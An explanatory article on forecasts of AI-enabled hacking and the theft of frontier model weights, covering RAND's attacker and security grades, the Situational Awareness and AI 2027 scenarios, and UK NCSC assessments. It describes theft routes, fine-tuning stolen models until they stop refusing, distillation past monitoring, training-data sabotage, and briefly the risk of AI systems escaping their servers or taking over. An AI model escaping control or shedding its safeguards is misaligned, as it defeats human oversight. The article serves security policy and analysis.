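# Forecasts of AI-enabled cyber attack and the security of frontier model weights

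## What model weights are, and how attackers and defences are graded

Since 2018, researchers, intelligence agencies and former employees of AI companies have published forecasts of how AI will change hacking. Many have also tried to predict whether someone will steal the files that hold the strongest AI models, and what spy agencies will do to take or protect them. The likely victims are frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models of their time, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Much of the field's vocabulary comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, in which RAND (2024), a US policy research institute, graded both the attackers who might try to steal a model and the defences that might stop them.

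### What a thief gets

A current AI model consists of a fixed set of calculations, called its architecture, and a very long list of numbers used in those calculations, called its weights. The weights start out more or less random. During training, the developer runs huge amounts of text and other data through the model and adjusts the weights slightly after each batch, until the outputs are good. The final weights encode what the model has learned, such as French grammar or how to find a flaw in a program.

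Weights are stored on disk as ordinary files. A copy works as well as the original, and copying leaves the original in place, so a theft can go unnoticed. The files are also large. RAND estimated that GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, was terabytes in size (a terabyte is a thousand gigabytes). Size helps the defender a little, since a long transfer is easier to spot and stop, but it has not always prevented leaks. By 2024 RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its day had leaked irreversibly, citing press reports about a Meta language model in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral.

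Stealing a model's weights mainly saves the thief the cost of training. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while running a model costs less than half a cent for roughly 750 words of output. At that rate, $78 million would pay for more than eleven trillion words from a stolen copy. The thief still needs computers to run the model and knowledge of its architecture. The architecture is harder to guard than the weights, because an engineer can remember it and a thief may be able to infer it from how the weights are laid out.

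Customers normally use a commercial model through the developer's servers, where the developer can block requests, watch for abuse and close accounts. Someone who steals the weights can run the model without these controls. NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, likewise observed that open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download, are harder to monitor for use and misuse when users run them on their own machines. A thief can also fine-tune the model, meaning train it a little further, for instance until it stops refusing dangerous requests.

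### Secrets, imitation and sabotage

Frontier developers can lose algorithmic secrets as well as weights. These are the unpublished methods behind a model, such as a better architecture, a way of cleaning data or a more efficient training procedure. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extended RAND's weight framework to cover them. Such methods matter because they substitute for hardware. Between 2012 and 2023, the computing power needed to bring a language model to a given standard halved about every eight months through better algorithms alone.

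Stolen weights give a thief a working model the same day. A stolen secret is useful only to someone with enough chips, data and engineers to apply it, but that person can then use it in every later model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of training models on human ratings of their answers. Anyone who had stolen that technique before it was published would have gained no model, but would have improved every model they trained afterwards. A criminal gang would therefore usually prefer the weights, but a state with its own data centres and research teams might well prefer the secret, or want both.

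Secrets are also far easier to leak or steal than weights. Participants in the RAND workshop behind that study remarked that the central idea of the transformer, the architecture that most language models use, could have leaked through an overheard phone call. Dean (2025), in *Security Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario AI 2027, compares one kilobyte of important secrets with two terabytes of weights and calls the difference about a millionfold, though those sizes differ by a factor of about two billion.

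Distillation is a way to imitate a model without access to its weights. The imitator asks the model many questions and trains another model on the answers, so that the second model acquires similar abilities. RAND lists distillation among its routes of attack, though an imitator, unlike someone who steals the weights, must still pay for some training and get the questions past the developer's monitoring.

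A saboteur aims to cause damage rather than to obtain the weights. An intruder who can read the weights may also be able to change them, and RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* lists degraded performance and targeted attacks among the possible results of stolen or altered weights. RAND's 2024 scales cover theft, copying and mimicry but not tampering or disruption, so a good grade on them is no evidence that a developer could resist sabotage. Dean forecasts both theft and sabotage, and measures sabotage by how much of a rival's gain in research speed the attacker prevents.

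### RAND's two scales

Readers need four terms to understand the grades. A zero-day is a software flaw that the maker does not yet know about, so no fix exists. An insider is someone with authorised access who steals or leaks, by choice or under pressure. An agent is an AI model set up to carry out many steps by itself, using software tools. The US National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) contrasts agents with passive tools that support a person's decisions. A cyber range is a simulated computer network built for testing attackers and defenders, human or AI.

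RAND based its scales on published evidence and interviews with 32 experts, including government security staff and people responsible for security at frontier developers. It grades attacks by operational capacity, from OC1 to OC5, and defences by security level, from SL1 to SL5. Each security level is meant to counter attacks of the same number. The figures below follow the 2024 definitions, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reproduced unchanged two years later.

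| Attack grade | Typical attacker | Comparable team and time | Budget, up to | Head start | Matching defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateurs, untargeted attacks | One person with limited expertise, several days | $1,000 | None | SL1: likely stops amateur attempts |
| OC2 | Professionals looking for easy openings | One broadly capable person, several weeks | $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure | SL2: likely stops most such efforts |
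| OC3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months | $1 million | Major attack infrastructure or, for insiders, access | SL3: likely stops crime syndicates or insiders |
| OC4 | Leading state agencies, standard operations | 100 people from several professions, one year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure, state powers such as legal cover | SL4: likely stops most such operations |
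| OC5 | The most capable states, top-priority operations | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years | $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades | SL5: could plausibly claim to stop most such operations |

The grades describe operations, and one country can run operations of more than one grade. According to RAND, the top cyber powers can mount OC4 operations more than 100 times a year, but OC5 covers only the handful of operations they care about most. Whether a company can keep out a particular state therefore depends on how badly that state wants the model. The budgets also understate a state's resources because they cover only a single operation. An agency that has spent years collecting zero-days and building access can use them again at very little extra cost.

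### What "secure at level 3" promises

Outsiders have recently placed the leading companies at around Level 3. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) relays a Financial Times account of 4 December 2026 that puts both companies at or just below that level.

A developer at SL3 can probably stop a well-funded criminal group or a disgruntled employee. SL2, by contrast, makes no allowance for insiders, even though RAND considered them one of the biggest risks to a company at that level. SL3 covers both criminal groups and insiders because robust defence against either takes a comparable investment, but the measures only partly overlap. SL3 gives no assurance against an employee whom a foreign intelligence service has recruited or planted, because that person is part of a larger operation with a state's money and tradecraft.

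RAND's definitions do not put a number on "likely", so Dean supplied one for forecasting. To meet a security level under Dean's test, a developer must have a 95 per cent chance of defeating an attempt by an attacker of the matching grade to take the weights in under two months. This stricter test still covers only one attempt. If attempts were independent, attackers would have a slightly better than even chance of succeeding at least once in fourteen attempts. Real attempts are not independent, because both sides learn, but repetition does favour the attacker. RAND attached the same caution to its estimates of what each grade of attacker can do.

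For each level, RAND listed benchmark measures, which at SL3 include reducing the number of people who can access the weights, but it described the lists as "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime". Experts largely agreed on the benchmarks for SL1 and SL2 but disagreed more about the higher levels. Some interviewees thought the SL3 measures would hold off every attacker, and others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. A claim to have reached SL3 is more informative than a claim to have reached SL4, because security experts agree much more about what SL3 means.

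In 2024, RAND called SL5 "currently not possible" and expected companies to need help from national security agencies to reach it. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a first draft written with frontier developers and government partners, starts with the requirements that take years to arrange, such as buildings and hardware.

The abbreviation WSL, for weight security level, has two meanings in these documents. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use it for the 2024 levels unchanged, and pair it with an insight security level (ISL) for algorithmic secrets. Dean uses it for the version with the 95 per cent test, and pairs it with a secrets security level (SSL), which allows at most one kilobyte to leak from the ten most valuable kilobytes of the past month. Under either scheme, a developer can score well for weights and badly for secrets.

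### Why hacking and theft belong in one forecast

RAND grades attacks in terms of people, time and money. An OC4 operation is about as capable as a hundred specialists working for a year. Skilled people are scarce, and Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, gives the difficulty of assembling enough of them as one reason cyberattacks have so rarely had broad and lasting effects. If agents can do part of the specialists' work, a ten-person gang may be able to run an operation that used to need a hundred people, and a defence that was adequate in 2024 becomes inadequate even though it hasn't changed. The gang would still lack a state's legal cover and its access to communications networks, so AI can take it only part of the way to OC4.

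There are signs of such a shift at the bottom of the scale. An earlier RAND study found no statistically significant benefit from giving people AI help with hacking tasks, and its participants almost never solved the harder ones. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues concluded in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (2026) that the AI of April 2026 had made offensive capability much more widely available than the language models of 2025 had, even to people without special expertise. Sella Nevo, the first-named author of RAND's 2024 report, expects the same trend to reach AI companies. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* counts weaker attackers strengthened by AI models among the threats to AI systems, alongside nation-state hackers.

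The dependence also runs the other way, because a model that is good at hacking becomes a hacking tool for whoever steals it. Anthropic announced such a model, Claude Mythos, on 7 April 2026. According to *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, Mythos found and exploited zero-days in every major operating system and web browser by itself. A thief with those weights could use the same ability against other targets, including other AI developers, and no company could refuse the requests or close the account. Forecasting how much a theft would matter therefore requires forecasting how well AI will hack, and the likelihood of theft affects who will have the best hacking tools and when.

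The link between AI hacking ability and the risk of weight theft has limits. Defenders can use the same models to find and fix their own flaws, although the National Academies point out that attackers need only one way in while defenders must block every one, and that careful repair is harder to speed up than attack. Some thefts also don't depend on software. RAND's routes to the weights include bribery, planted job candidates and physical entry, and a better hacking agent helps less with these. Human routes matter even more for algorithmic secrets. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted ranked human intelligence work, including what employees let slip in conversation, as the highest-priority threat. A jump in AI hacking ability should therefore raise the estimated risk to weights more than the estimated risk to secrets, which were already easy to lose.

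## Two scenarios: Situational Awareness and AI 2027

Two scenarios by former OpenAI researchers and their collaborators give dates for AI-enabled cyber attacks and the theft of model weights. Leopold Aschenbrenner published the essay Situational Awareness on 4 June 2024. In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published AI 2027, a month-by-month story of AI overtaking people at every mental task, with numerical forecasts. Both assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost any mental work as well as people, could arrive around 2027. Much of their urgency about security depends on that date.

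### Why Aschenbrenner expected a leak by mid-2026

Aschenbrenner had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems smarter than their makers. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (2026) relays his account that OpenAI dismissed him in spring 2024 after he sent its board a memo about security, though other disputes also came up. OpenAI has not commented publicly on the specifics.

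Aschenbrenner's argument starts from the fact that a trained model is one large file, so a country that copied it would match everything its rival had spent on chips and researchers. In 2024 he did not think this mattered much, because a stolen GPT-4 would do little for China. Theft would become dangerous once a model could do AI research by itself, since the thief could set copies of it to work on building something better. The scenario in Situational Awareness that worried him most was the theft of such a model just before AI begins to improve itself rapidly. He also thought that protecting weights against a state would take years, because it requires new hardware and differently designed data centres, so companies would have to start long before they had a model that needed this level of protection.

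Aschenbrenner thought algorithmic secrets needed protection immediately. The leading companies were already looking for ways past the "data wall", the point at which developers run out of useful text to train on, so the secrets behind AGI could leak years before its weights existed. He estimated ordinary algorithmic progress at half an order of magnitude a year, or about threefold, close to the pace since 2012. At this rate, two years of secrets are equivalent to a tenfold increase in computing power, and four years to a hundredfold increase. He guessed that US export controls on chips raised Chinese companies' computing costs about threefold, so a single year of leaked secrets would offset the effect of the controls.

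He then argued that the companies protected neither asset properly. Thousands of people had access to the most important secrets, he wrote, with almost no background checks, and staff discussed their work at parties in San Francisco. Most of this is anecdotal, but he had firmer evidence from Google, probably the best protected of the companies. Its AI division, Google DeepMind, placed itself at level 0 of its own security scale, and he judged that keeping out a country like North Korea would require level 3. US authorities had also recently arrested a Chinese national over the theft of AI code from Google. He also quoted the investor Marc Andreessen's assumption that China was already downloading all American AI research every night, for which Andreessen gave no evidence.

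Aschenbrenner concluded from these premises that American companies would develop the key breakthroughs for AGI within 12 to 24 months and promptly leak them to China. He thought secrecy was still possible, since perhaps only a few dozen people at a company need to know how a given breakthrough works in detail, and some trading firms keep secrets that an employee could give away in an hour's conversation. If China made stealing model weights its first priority, however, he thought only government help and measures such as isolated data centres could reduce its chances of success to single-digit percentages.

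Aschenbrenner argued that such precautions were worthwhile even if they slowed companies down, because a country is better off if its researchers work at 90 per cent of full speed and keep their results than if they work at full speed and lose everything. A single company, though, has little reason to accept the delay if its competitors do not. He also rejected the idea that the United States could lose its secrets and still stay narrowly ahead. A lead of one or two months would not leave time to make powerful AI safe, as a lead of one or two years would.

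Aschenbrenner's historical example is the atomic bomb. In 1940 Enrico Fermi reluctantly agreed not to publish measurements showing that graphite could work in a reactor. German physicists had measured graphite wrongly, had no published result to correct them, and turned to heavy water instead. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* objects that bomb-makers also needed scarce uranium or plutonium, which states could control, whereas anyone who obtains leaked weights can copy them endlessly. This is a good objection to hopes of containing AI after a theft, but a weaker one to the case for preventing the theft, since weights that nobody can recover are all the more worth guarding.

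The leak prediction covered the 12 to 24 months after publication, a period that ended in June 2026. Whether it came true is hard to judge, because successful espionage is kept secret and Aschenbrenner did not list the breakthroughs he meant. He also wrote both that the leak "will" happen and that it "may well" happen without better security. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* treats R1 as a sign that methods spread through published papers and reverse engineering. China could therefore have acquired the methods within the predicted period without stealing them.

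Aschenbrenner also expected American companies to be years ahead of Chinese ones if they could keep their secrets. This prediction is easier to measure. In August 2026 Kokotajlo and colleagues put the gap at about four months on a combined measure of capability, though they add in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that the measure may understate the gap. A serious leak would produce a gap that small, but so would publication, imitation or independent discovery.

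Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, disputed Aschenbrenner's timeline rather than his account of security. Kannegieter argued that language models could not reason, that good training data might run out, and that nobody knew how to stop models from making things up. In one survey, AI researchers gave even odds of automating work like their own by 2060. Kannegieter argued that if AGI was at least a decade away, a crash programme to win a race by 2027 would do needless harm, and noted that Aschenbrenner was raising money for an investment fund based on the view that AGI would arrive sooner.

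The doubts about reasoning look weaker now. OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length, later in 2024, and *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* found that most of the essay's forecasts about technology and infrastructure were on track or had come true by May 2026. The essay's political forecasts did much worse. For example, Aschenbrenner expected the US government to tighten export controls, but it loosened them. Forecasting state theft requires both kinds of prediction, because theft depends on how valuable the models become and how badly a government wants them.

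### The theft in AI 2027

A theft much like the one Aschenbrenner feared is the turning point of AI 2027, which follows two invented companies, OpenBrain in the United States and DeepCent in China. The team ran about 25 tabletop exercises and took comments from more than 100 people. Eli Lifland, a co-author, said in episode 50 of the podcast AXRP (2026) that they tried to give their most likely answer on the largest questions, such as timing and government involvement, and then filled in details they knew were individually unlikely. By that standard, a theft in a different month or of a different model would not count heavily against the scenario.

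At the start of 2026 in AI 2027, OpenBrain is at SL2. Its model Agent-1 speeds up the company's research on algorithms by 50 per cent, so a thief could hope for nearly the same speedup. By the middle of the year OpenBrain is at SL3, and the Chinese government has begun to merge the country's AI companies and gather their chips at one heavily guarded site. Chinese intelligence believes it can steal the weights, but perhaps only once, because OpenBrain would notice and tighten its security. China's leaders must choose between stealing Agent-1 now and waiting for a better model that may be better defended.

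They wait, and in February 2027 they take Agent-2, which can triple the pace of research. An AI system that monitors OpenBrain's network traffic notices the transfer, and the company tells the White House. The President orders cyberattacks on DeepCent in retaliation, but they do little immediate damage because China has by then moved 40 per cent of its AI computing power to the guarded site and cut the site's outside connections. Russia also tries to steal the model but fails because it spent too little on getting spies into the right places.

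Situational Awareness and AI 2027 differ on how much stolen secrets are worth. Aschenbrenner thought that failure to protect them was the most likely way for China to stay competitive. In AI 2027, Chinese spies have been inside OpenBrain for years and routinely take secrets, but DeepCent is still about six months behind because China has only about 12 per cent of the world's AI computing power and its weaker models give its researchers less help. Stealing the weights closes most of the gap because the stolen model itself does research. Aschenbrenner's emphasis on secrets looks right if AI contributes little to AI research, but the weights are more valuable if it contributes a great deal.

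In AI 2027, US officials care most about Agent-2's hacking ability. One copy is slightly worse than the best human hackers, but thousands of copies can work at once. Scott Alexander, the blogger who rewrote the scenario's text, predicted in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* that AI hacking would frighten people before AI-enabled bioterrorism did. He reasoned that AI was improving especially fast at coding, that hacking needs no laboratory, and that there are more hackers than would-be terrorists. He expected governments to face strong pressure to step in as a result.

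### From puzzle scores to teams of hackers

Romeo Dean, then a computer science student at Harvard, worked on the project part-time and wrote its security forecast. He started from Cybench, a collection of 40 problems from four professional-level hacking competitions. In these "capture the flag" competitions, teams try to break into a deliberately flawed program or system and recover a hidden piece of text that proves they got in. The first-solve time, which is how long the fastest team took on a problem, ranges from 2 minutes to 25 hours.

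The forecast is for a company's best model, whether or not the public can use it. Dean allowed the model ten attempts at each problem and required that it cost no more than people would charge for the same work. He fitted the scores to a logistic curve, which rises slowly, then steeply, and flattens as it nears 100 per cent. On this curve, the leading American company scores 40 per cent in December 2024, 80 per cent a year later and 100 per cent by December 2026.

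A perfect score leaves no room to measure further improvement, so Dean introduced the hacking horizon. An AI has a hacking horizon of five hours if it can solve half of the hacking tasks that would take a team of five top professionals five hours. To convert Cybench scores into horizons, he first assumed that solving nearly all competition problems of a given length corresponds to solving about half of real tasks, because competition problems are better defined. He then divided the length by five, because organisers choose problems that somebody can solve, whereas a team attacking a real target might have to try around five approaches before one worked. A perfect score on problems of up to 25 hours therefore became a horizon of five hours.

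The horizon also converts into a number of hackers. Dean expected a horizon of 400 hours by August 2027. Five people working for 400 hours put in 2,000 person-hours, the same as 250 people working an eight-hour day. On this reckoning, the AI could do as much in one day as 250 top hackers. The same total is also equal to ten hackers working 200 hours each, or about a month. The table shows his main forecasts for the leading American company. The security levels are on his stricter version of RAND's scale, where 3.3 means the company has reached level 3 and is about a third of the way to level 4.

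| Leading US company | Dec 2025 | Dec 2026 | Apr 2027 | Aug 2027 | Dec 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight security level | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.8 | 4.3 | 5 |
| Secrets security level | 2.0 | 2.4 | 3.3 | 3.9 | 5 |
| Cybench score | 80% | 100% | – | – | – |
| Hacking horizon | 50 minutes | 5 hours | 24 hours | 400 hours | 200,000 hours |
| Speed-up of AI research | 1.3× | 2× | 5× | 25× | 1,000× |
| Top hackers matched for one day | 1 | 3 | 15 | 250 | 100,000 |
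| Staff with broad access to secrets | 1,500 | 2,000 | 300 | 200 | 100 |
| Of these, leaking to China | 10 | 20 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Slowdown it inflicts on its Chinese rival | under 1% | 2% | 3% | 10% | 40% |
| Slowdown its rival inflicts on it | under 1% | 1% | 2% | 3% | 5% |

At 2,000 working hours a year, a task of 200,000 hours would occupy a five-person team for a century.

### Security, spies and sabotage

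Dean put companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic at level 2 for weight security as of December 2024, mainly because he assumed about 1,000 employees at the leading company could handle the weights in their daily work. He thought Google might already be at level 3. He expected the others to reach level 3 in 2026, when their models began to speed up research enough to make a six-month lead worth defending. The size of the weights would also make them harder to steal for a while. He expected frontier weights to grow from 4 terabytes in December 2025 to 10 in April 2027, then shrink to 5 by the end of that year as algorithms became more efficient.

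A company between levels 3 and 4 cannot be confident of stopping a state's intelligence service, so the theft in early 2027 is consistent with the security forecast. The forecast does not imply the theft, however, because Dean attached no probability to what happens below level 4. The timing therefore rests on a judgement about when China would decide to try. After the theft, Dean expected an all-out government effort to bring OpenBrain from level 3 to level 5 in about a year. Polls of security professionals informed several of these estimates, though some polls had only ten respondents.

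In the table, secrets are less secure than weights until the last date. Dean thought an amateur with a few thousand dollars might already be able to obtain an important secret. To estimate the number of spies, he started from the Manhattan Project, where he estimated that roughly 0.5 per cent of the 1,000 most important staff were spies, and raised the share to 1 per cent for 2026. The number of leakers then falls, mostly because fewer people have access. AI takes over enough of the research for OpenBrain to shut out 90 per cent of the 2,000 people who had known its secrets.

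Sabotage begins in 2026 with minor attempts to corrupt training data and becomes serious only after the theft. Dean expected both sides to prefer hidden sabotage at first, because an undiscovered fault can waste weeks of a rival's work, and to act more openly later. China would be well defended, with its researchers and chips in one isolated place, while American data centres would be scattered. But by December 2027 the American hacking horizon would be fifty times China's 4,000 hours, enough to cut DeepCent's research speed-up by 40 per cent, from about 333 times the normal pace to 200 times. Even the most successful sabotage in the forecast therefore removes only part of the gain from AI. For 2028, Dean tentatively expected defence to have the advantage.

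The supplement also considers whether AI systems might themselves take over or escape from the servers they run on. Dean put this risk at 1 per cent or less until the end of 2026 and much higher a year later.

### How much depends on the speed of AI research

Up to December 2026, the forecast bases the hacking horizon on Cybench scores. After that, Dean assumed that hacking ability would rise with the speed-up of AI research. AI 2027 calls this speed-up the AI R&D progress multiplier. It compares a company's progress on algorithms with what the company would achieve without AI help. At a multiplier of 2, a company makes as much progress in one week as it would in two weeks without AI.

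Dean printed no formula for the link, but a simple one reproduces his American figures. If *m* is the multiplier, the hacking horizon in hours is close to

5 × (*m* / 2)^1.7

The formula gives 24, 366 and about 194,000 hours for multipliers of 5, 25 and 1,000, while Dean's table has 24, 400 and 200,000. Each doubling of the research speed-up roughly triples the horizon. The December 2027 figure of 200,000 hours therefore contains no evidence about hacking beyond the starting point of five hours. If the multiplier at that date were 100 instead of 1,000, the formula would give about 3,900 hours, and if it were 10, it would give 77. The Chinese figures fit the formula less well. A multiplier of 200 should give more than 12,000 hours, but Dean has 4,000, so some of the Chinese figures must reflect separate judgement.

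Kokotajlo and his co-authors called their forecast through 2026 much better grounded than what follows, and in AI 2027 they wrote that the events of 2027 might unfold up to about five times faster or slower than described. At the slow end, December 2027 would look like March 2027 in the forecast, with a horizon of less than 24 hours instead of 200,000 hours. At the fast end, the horizon would reach 200,000 hours by about March 2027.

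The starting point is also uncertain. Cybench was less than a year old when Dean fitted the curve, and the five-hour figure depends on the slowest few of its 40 problems. A 2026 study described in Import AI (2026) used seven hacking benchmarks and 291 new tasks, for which ten professionals helped to estimate how long people need. The division by five is also less cautious than it looks, because it makes sense only if dead ends hinder the AI more than they hinder people. If real targets take people longer because of dead ends, an AI that coped with them as well as people do would have a longer horizon than its competition scores suggest.

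Converting the time horizon from hours into a number of hackers adds further problems. Dean defined the horizon at a 50 per cent success rate but the number of hackers by tasks that the AI completes 95 per cent of the time, without adjusting for the difference. An AI that succeeds half the time on 400-hour tasks would reach 95 per cent only on shorter ones, so 250 hackers is too high by his own definition. He also treated 250 people working for a day as equal to five people working for ten weeks. He acknowledged that large teams include weaker members but can divide up the work, and assumed that the two effects cancel.

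Some of the published numbers are inconsistent. A Chinese horizon of 4,000 hours should equal 2,500 hackers for a day, but Dean's table gives 5,000. In a footnote on sabotage, China cuts the American speed-up from 27.78 to 25 in August 2027, a 10 per cent slowdown, but the table gives 3 per cent for the United States and 10 per cent for China. These inconsistencies do not change the overall picture, but they are a reason not to treat the later columns as precise.

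The forecast does not cover distillation, in which someone trains a copy of a model on its answers. Dean measured the danger to weights by how quickly an attacker would have to move a file of several terabytes. Distillation doesn't require moving that file, so even if a company reached level 5 for weights, others could still copy much of what its model can do.

### Objections and corrections since publication

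The main dispute has been about speed. Forecasters at FutureSearch, a company that built its own versions of the team's models, expected highly capable AI programmers later than Kokotajlo and Lifland did, because of research bottlenecks, commercial incentives and government intervention. They found the scenario far-fetched at the time, but a year later they thought many of its specific predictions were uncomfortably close to events.

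Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, accepted most of the timeline for the sake of argument but questioned whether hacking, among other methods, would let an AI overpower humanity, since defenders would have advanced AI too. Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, agreed that slower progress would leave more room for defensive technology. He doubted that such technology would help if the defenders' AI was six months behind the attacker's, or if the only AI able to build the defences was the one they needed protection from. Their disagreement concerns the scenario's ending and doesn't affect the forecast of Chinese theft, but it is relevant to sabotage, where Dean also had to guess whether better AI would help attackers or defenders more.

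The team has corrected several of its claims. In July 2025 it pushed back its median date for a superhuman AI programmer by a year and a half, and in November it added a note that 2027 had been its most likely year for AGI, not its median. In December it replaced an incorrectly drawn graph of expected progress in coding. Dean's numbers have not changed. When the researcher Rohin Shah pointed out that they had China reaching level 3 for weights slightly earlier than the story implied, Dean agreed but left them alone because the difference was small.

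A more important correction concerns the research speed-up. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, published by the AI Futures Project in February 2026, put overall progress at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, with the speed-up among the measures that lagged. Part of the reason was that the team's initial estimate of the speed-up was too high. When it published AI 2027, it had not seen a trial by the testing group METR in which experienced programmers took longer with AI tools than without. A team member wrote in reply to a reader that the speed-up in late 2025 was about what they had believed it to be early that year. The review also judged AI very strong at helping people to hack, but found it unclear how well AI could hack alone. Hacking ability may therefore follow the research speed-up less closely than Dean assumed, in which case a delay in automating research would not delay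 hacking ability equally.

The team's dates have since moved closer again. In April 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for the full automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028 (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). By August, the team estimated that events were running at 70 to 90 per cent of the speed in *AI 2027*. At 75 per cent, counting from the scenario's publication, the theft set in February 2027 would happen around September 2027. The team's later scenario about what governments ought to do, *AI 2040*, has superintelligence arriving in 2030 if they do nothing decisive.

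In their August review, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo and colleagues also found two errors in the scenario's account of mid-2026 that are relevant to theft. They judged that OpenAI and Anthropic did not merit the SL3 rating that OpenBrain has by then, because the companies were not yet secure against current AI agents, though their weights alone might be better protected. They also saw no sign that China had merged its AI companies or made computing power a top priority. Weaker American security makes theft easier than the scenario assumed. But in the scenario, China steals the weights after its leaders commit to winning the race, and the team had seen no such commitment by August 2026.

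## Judgements by intelligence agencies, think tanks and polled experts

Most people who forecast AI-enabled hacking do so without scenarios or fitted curves. Intelligence agencies and think tanks usually state what they expect over the next few years and how confident they are, and some researchers have polled security professionals. These judgements are less precise than Dean's table of dates, but most do not depend on guessing how much AI will speed up its own development.

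### Expectations before chatbots

Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) argued in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* that AI would free attackers from having to choose between scale and quality, an argument that recurs in most later forecasts. Attackers at the time could send one crude message to a million people, or spend hours on a message that would fool one person. If AI did the tailoring, more people could mount good attacks, more often and against more targets. The 26 authors, two of whom later co-founded Anthropic, also expected automated hacking, faked voices and attacks on AI systems themselves. They considered only technology that existed or seemed plausible within five years, and they left open whether attackers or defenders would have the advantage in the long run.

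Buchanan, Bansemer and colleagues (2020), at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), were more sceptical. *Automating Cyber Attacks* argued that most attackers had no obvious need for machine learning, because ordinary automation already did what they wanted. Free tools came with thousands of ready-made attacks, and in 2016 Russian military intelligence had sent more than 9,000 deceptive links in its campaign against senior Democrats. Machine learning needed relevant data and was complicated to use. The researchers expected the earliest gains in spearphishing (fraudulent messages tailored to their recipients). In the longer term, they thought reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from the success of its own actions, had the most potential.

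Buchanan and colleagues also said they would change their minds if machine learning became easier to use. Chatbots made it easier from late 2022 by letting anyone use a powerful model without collecting data or training anything. Their guess about reinforcement learning has held up too, because developers have used it to train the models that reason at length and work as agents.

### What the NCSC's probability words mean

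The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, published forecasts of AI hacking in January 2024, May 2025 and November 2026. It uses a yardstick shared by UK intelligence analysts, which assigns a range of probabilities to each phrase describing likelihood. A "remote chance" is up to about 5 per cent, "highly unlikely" is 10 to 20, "unlikely" 25 to 35, "realistic possibility" 40 to 50, "likely" 55 to 75, "highly likely" 80 to 90, and "almost certain" 95 or more.

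Some of these phrases are easy to misread. "A realistic possibility" means almost even odds, which is more likely than it sounds. An event the agency calls "unlikely" should still happen about three times in ten, so one such event would not show that the agency was wrong.

### January 2024: more attacks, and the biggest gains for novices

The NCSC first looked two years ahead, in *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*. It judged that AI would "almost certainly" increase the volume and heighten the impact of cyber attacks, mainly by improving attackers' existing methods. It assumed no breakthrough in transformative AI in that time, and warned that one could significantly affect malware and zero-days.

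The agency then estimated how much AI would help three groups of attackers with each stage of an attack. On its scale, "uplift" is a larger gain than "moderate uplift".

| Stage of attack | Most capable states | Other capable states, firms that sell to states, organised crime | Less skilled hackers for hire, opportunistic criminals, activists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researching the target | Moderate uplift | Moderate uplift | Uplift |
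| Tricking people, phishing, passwords | Uplift | Uplift | Significant uplift, from a low base |
| Malware and tools to exploit flaws | Realistic possibility of uplift | Minimal uplift | Moderate uplift, from a low base |
| Moving through the victim's network | Minimal uplift | Minimal uplift | No uplift |
| Taking data out | Uplift | Uplift | Uplift |

Novices gain most in this table because they start with so little capability. AI could write them a convincing email in good English, but it could not guide them through a network they had broken into. The agency thought this help for novices would "likely" add to the global threat from ransomware, in which criminals lock up a victim's data and demand payment. It expected the most capable states to benefit most in advanced operations because they had the money, experts and data.

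The NCSC's emphasis on data has held up less well. It thought AI could produce malware that evades security filters only if trained on good examples, and saw a realistic possibility that some states had large enough collections. Withers (2025) observed in *Tipping the Scales*, a report for the Washington think tank CNAS, that the top coding models had all been general-purpose language models or derived from them, rather than trained only on code. If hacking follows the same pattern, a private collection of malware is worth less than access to the best general model, and stealing such a model becomes more attractive.

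### May 2025: faster use of flaws, and a divide between organisations

In 2024 the NCSC expected AI to help attackers mainly with tricking people. Its second assessment, *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, judged that the most significant development would "highly likely" come from AI that helps attackers find software flaws and write code to exploit them. The agency still considered it highly likely that AI would increase the volume and impact of intrusions by improving existing methods.

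The NCSC also judged that AI would "almost certainly" shorten the time between the disclosure of a software flaw and its first use in an attack, which had already shrunk to days. When a software maker releases a fix, attackers can study it to find the flaw, then target anyone who has not installed it. In 2024 the agency had rated a similar acceleration as highly likely. The NCSC thought the shorter interval would highly likely increase the danger to critical national infrastructure and its suppliers, especially where the equipment that controls physical processes is poorly protected.

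Shorter intervals hurt slow organisations most. The agency saw only a remote chance that everyone would have AI for cyber defence by 2027, so it judged that there would almost certainly be a "digital divide" between systems that keep pace with AI-enabled attackers and a large number that do not. It also saw a realistic possibility that critical systems would become more vulnerable to advanced attackers by 2027 if defences lagged or stayed the same. This last judgement is conditional, so good progress in defence would not make it wrong.

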